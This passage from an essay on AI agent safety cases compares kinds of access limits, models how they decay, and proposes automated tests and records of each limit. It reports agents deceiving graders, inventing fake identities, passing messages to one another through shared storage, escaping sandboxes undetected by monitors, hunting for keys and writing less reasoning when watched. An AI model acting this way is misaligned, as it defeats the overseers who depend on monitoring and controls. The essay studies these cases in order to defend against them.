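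The policy also has to be right. A proof about Cowork's first allowlist would have confirmed that files could go only to approved addresses, even though an attacker's account was at one of them. Some policies can't be written in this form. A harness can block every post to GitHub, but if it allows posts, it has no rule for telling honest ones from those that use fake identities, like the ones Mythos 5 invented during AISI's test. Moon and Varshney put truthfulness and manipulation outside the method's scope for this reason.

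They also found a proof that was correct but worthless. For one of the example agents, a Claude model that could see the agent's code left a field in the specification empty. The safety condition on that field was then true because the field contained nothing that could violate it, and the proof passed all three of the quality checks they had designed. A safety case that cites a list of absent tools can fail in a similar way, because every sentence in it can be accurate even if nothing restrains the agent.

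Moon and Varshney also write, "An agent that cannot issue an action cannot succeed at it." This seems to apply to unconfigured limits too, since the action is missing, but the two kinds of limit differ in what it takes to add that action. In a verified harness, the proof covers the list of possible actions, so adding one requires new proof. A colleague can add a tool to an ordinary agent without that step.

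An experiment in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026) gives some support to the strict view, although both arrangements it tested ended with zero violations. Agents that had only a written rule made no prohibited attempts in 384 runs. Agents subject to a strict external check made prohibited attempts in 51 of 384 runs, and the check blocked every attempt. The result for the written rule is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with prohibited attempts in up to about 0.8% of runs. Nothing in that arrangement would block such an attempt, whereas the external check provides a mechanism that can be inspected.

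However, a weaker check did worse than the written rule. It let violations through in 22 runs, apparently because it used less information than the rule depended on. "Enforced" describes where a limit sits and what it does when triggered, so a badly designed enforced limit can still prevent fewer violations than a good instruction.

The main objection to the strict view is that it ignores useful information. An agent without a bank credential is less likely to pay a fraudulent invoice today than an agent with one, even if nothing would stop somebody from supplying the credential tomorrow. A reviewer who gives no credit for this treats the two agents alike, and the owner loses one reason to withhold the credential. Very few agents now in use would pass a review under the strict view.

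### Treating missing access as evidence with a date on it

A more lenient reviewer could accept that "the agent has no bank credential" was true when somebody checked, and stop relying on it once the agent's access changes. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) makes a related argument about groups of agents, using the term *constraint drift* for the way rules lose their practical force as agents delegate tasks, pass on information and use tools. The fact that somebody stated a rule at the start is then poor evidence that it still has any effect.

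A simple model shows how fast such evidence ages. Suppose people supply a missing credential at a constant rate of *r* per month. The chance that nobody supplies it in a very short time d*t* is 1 − *r*·d*t*, and multiplying these chances together over *T* months gives

chance that it is still missing = e^(−*rT*).

If the chance of the credential being added is about one in ten each month (an invented rate, *r* = 0.1), there is a 55% chance that it is still missing after six months. Over those six months, the sentence in the safety case is true about 75% of the time on average. To keep that average above 95%, somebody has to check again about once a month.

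Many arguments depend on several things being absent at once. Suppose an argument needs five things to stay absent, and each appears independently at an invented rate of 0.1 per month. The chance that all five are still absent after six months is e^(−3), or about 5%.

The formula is unreliable for several reasons. Access tends to arrive in bursts, such as when a team takes on a new project, rather than at a constant rate. The five absences are probably not independent, because a person who connects one service often connects others the same week, which would make 5% too low. The agent can also raise the rate itself. Anthropic found that Claude Code sometimes stops to ask for a credential, and another agent searched the computer for keys. Nobody has published a measured value of *r* for any company.

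The same formula applies to enforced limits, though with a lower rate, since fewer people can change them.

A defender of the strict view can reply that a date is useless if nobody hears about the change that ended it. In the hypothetical case of the agent that wrote server reports, three sensible people widened its access, and none knew about the safety case. This is a serious problem, but companies can reduce it without blocking anything. Credentials usually come from a central system, which could notify the owner of the safety case whenever it issues a new one to an agent. It would be harder to notice when a vendor adds a function to a service the agent already uses.

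### Relying on the model and watching it

Companies that run agents with wide access can't rest their case on either view. In its April report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic reasons that harm requires two things, that the model attempts something and that the attempt succeeds. It therefore assesses alignment separately from monitoring and security:

chance of harm = chance of an attempt × chance that the attempt succeeds.

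On this reasoning, a good disposition can make up for a weak barrier. With invented numbers, a model that attempts something terrible once in a million tasks and succeeds in half of its attempts is 20 times safer than one that attempts it once in a thousand tasks and succeeds in one attempt in a hundred. Wide access is useful, so it will probably keep growing, and an owner can reduce both the chance of an attempt and the chance that it succeeds without taking access away.

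The best evidence for monitoring comes from the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI writes that the monitor it now runs, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The agents had written openly in that reasoning, even about their attempts to deceive the automated graders. OpenAI now also expects the people on call to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm. In June, staff had looked into an alert and let the test continue. However, OpenAI made its claim about the monitor in hindsight, and it is judging its own system.

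Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, adds that labs tightened restrictions quickly after the summer's incidents, but the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do. An owner who can't see an agent probing its limits won't know when to strengthen them.

But monitoring is getting harder. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) defines *monitorability* as the extent to which monitors can catch a particular AI system. AISI tracked the properties that monitorability depends on while testing new models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

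In one experiment, AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 got past both the sandbox and the monitor, according to the Chinese news report 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The figure for earlier models was below 15%. The 45% excludes runs in which the model refused, which made up 64% of its runs overall. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, about 16% of all its runs there ended in an undetected escape. The model tested was a pre-release version with its safeguards off.

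Reading the reasoning as well would help less than it used to. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about six minutes. A model that can reason this much without writing has less need to put its plans where a monitor can read them. OpenAI found in its own tests that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew a monitor was watching.

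The alignment half of the argument also has problems. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated AISI's July test in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. So a model can answer correctly about harm and still be unsafe to rely on. Anthropic also acknowledged in its April report that it had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It judged them tolerable for Mythos Preview but wrote that this standard of rigor would not be enough for more capable models.

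Monitoring is still useful. AISI values it, especially where bad behavior is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, and its monitor caught almost all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. This suggests that monitoring works better with a strong sandbox, which forces an agent to do something long and complicated to get out, than with a weak one, which allows short, quiet escapes that the monitor often misses.

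### Many runs, and barriers that fail together

If a barrier fails with probability *q* in each run, and the runs are independent, it holds through *n* runs with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs. With an invented failure rate of one in 100,000, a barrier would have a 24% chance of holding through that many runs.

For a 99% chance of surviving them all, *q* would have to be about one in 14 million, and testing could hardly establish that. As a rule of thumb, *n* trials without a failure show with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that *q* is below even one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 trials without a failure. This is a good argument for the strict view, because a reviewer who needs a rate that low can't rely on a clean record and has to understand the mechanism.

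The assumption that runs are independent is the weak point. In Anthropic's tests, the network was open in the affected environments every time, so the first run was as exposed as the last. Checking every route once would have helped more than any number of runs without incident. At OpenAI, the runs influenced one another. Each agent that left notes about a flaw made the next one more likely to succeed, so *q* rose as the tests went on, and a rate measured in the first week would have been far too low for the last week.

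A similar caution applies to adding a second barrier, which helps less if both barriers can fail from the same cause. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each barrier fails 1% of the time. If their failures are unrelated, both fail together 0.01% of the time. If instead a tenth of each barrier's failures have a cause that also makes the other fail, shared causes defeat both 0.1% of the time. The remaining failures, 0.9% for each barrier, coincide about 0.008% of the time (0.9% × 0.9%). Both barriers then fail together about 0.11% of the time, roughly 11 times the first figure. A third barrier with the same weakness would only reduce this to 0.10%.

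Some failures in the incidents shared a cause. OpenAI's package service gave agents both a place to leave messages and a way onto the internet. A monitor built on the same model as the agent might share the agent's blind spots. OpenAI now wants several overlapping, independent controls for each security objective, so that an attacker has to get past all of them at once.

A fixed share of one tenth still underestimates the chance that both barriers fail when a capable agent is testing them. An agent that gets past the first barrier has shown unusual skill or persistence, so it is more likely than average to get past the second. A reviewer should use the formula to see how quickly a claim of independence exaggerates the protection, and should not quote the 0.11% as an estimate.

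### Tests that run without anyone asking

A security invariant, such as "agents on separate tasks cannot exchange information", describes an outcome, so a program can test it without knowing which mechanism is supposed to secure it. A simple automated test of that invariant might work like this:

1. The test starts two containers exactly as it would for real jobs, with the same credentials and network rules.
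2. A program in the first container writes a random string everywhere it can.
3. A program in the second container searches everything it can read for that string.
4. If the string turns up, the test fails, the system stops new jobs and somebody gets an alert.

The test also needs a control. The same two programs should run where communication is allowed, and the string must arrive. Otherwise, a broken test would give the same result as a barrier that works.

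The system can run such a test every day and after every change to the environment. Frequent testing suits limits that several small changes can break together, because no engineer would think to retest after any one of them.

A test like this might well have exposed OpenAI's first message board, since agents could store files in the package service with a credential they all had. Trying to connect to the internet from every machine would have exposed the open network in Anthropic's tests. For Cowork, a test could have included an attempt to upload a file with a stranger's key. But an automated test checks only what its author thought of. OpenAI's second message board used folder names, so a test that only wrote files would have passed while agents were using the board. No test could have covered every website that DSEwiki's visitors might have edited.

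OpenAI wants to use AI agents to test its own environments, and these could search more widely, though in August the company was still working towards continuous testing. It is also adding automated probes, and decoys that no legitimate job would touch, so any contact with a decoy is a sign of trouble. Test results also depend on which agent does the testing. *AI Safeguards as Affordance Modulation* argues that every safeguard rests on an assumption about the kind of agents and environment it will face, and that a safeguard tuned to human users may not hold for AI agents. By the same reasoning, passing a test against last year's model is weak evidence that a safeguard will hold against a newer one.

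Automated tests are useful for unconfigured limits too. A daily test could have the invoice agent try to make a harmless payment and check that it fails. At the invented rate of 0.1 per month, the chance that somebody has supplied the credential since yesterday's test is about 0.3%, compared with 45% six months after the last check. The test only detects the change, though, and an agent may need only seconds to do damage. An owner can remove most of that risk by not letting the agent start until it has passed that day's test. This adds an enforced limit to the unconfigured one, because a mechanism outside the agent blocks the whole job unless the test has passed.

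### What to write down for each limit

The calculations need four facts about a limit. The first is its kind, which shows whether anything would block the action. The second is its owner, whose decisions set the rate *r*. The third is the date of its last test, which is when *T* starts, and the record of that test should include which model did the testing and what access it had. The fourth is the change that would void the limit, so that people know to stop relying on it if that change happens before the next test is due.

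These entries, for the hypothetical invoice agent, are invented.

| Claim | Kind | Owner | Last test | Change that voids it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It can contact only the bank and the mail server | Enforced | Network team | 1 December, current model, from inside the sandbox | An edit to the allowlist, a new function at either address, a new model |
| It cannot add a supplier | Unconfigured | Finance systems manager | 1 December, attempt failed | A new tool or credential, or permission to run code |
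| It asks before paying more than €5,000 | Instructed | Head of accounts | 20 November, no breach in 1,000 trial invoices | A new model, an edited prompt, much longer runs |
| It cannot read payroll files | Assumed | Nobody | None | Unknown |

The first entry should count fully for the connections it blocks, but not for what the agent does at the two approved addresses. The supplier entry should count until the next test or change in access. The rule about large payments is evidence that breaches will be rare, with a true rate probably below 0.3% on invoices like those in the trial. The payroll entry should not count until somebody checks it.

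How much the owner can rely on the last three entries depends on the possible harm. If the agent could do something irreversible, the strict view is worth its drawbacks, and the owner should cross out every entry that is not enforced and check whether the argument still holds. If the bank can undo a mistake the next morning, a recent test and a clear instruction may be enough.

If people have to fill in this record by hand, it will add paperwork and go stale, like the safety case it belongs to. But each test can record its own date, and the system that issues credentials can mark an entry void when it issues a new credential. A person has to supply the owner's name, which may be the most revealing entry. In Anthropic's security tests, two companies had misunderstood each other about the network, and a blank "owner" field would have prompted them to ask about it before the first run.
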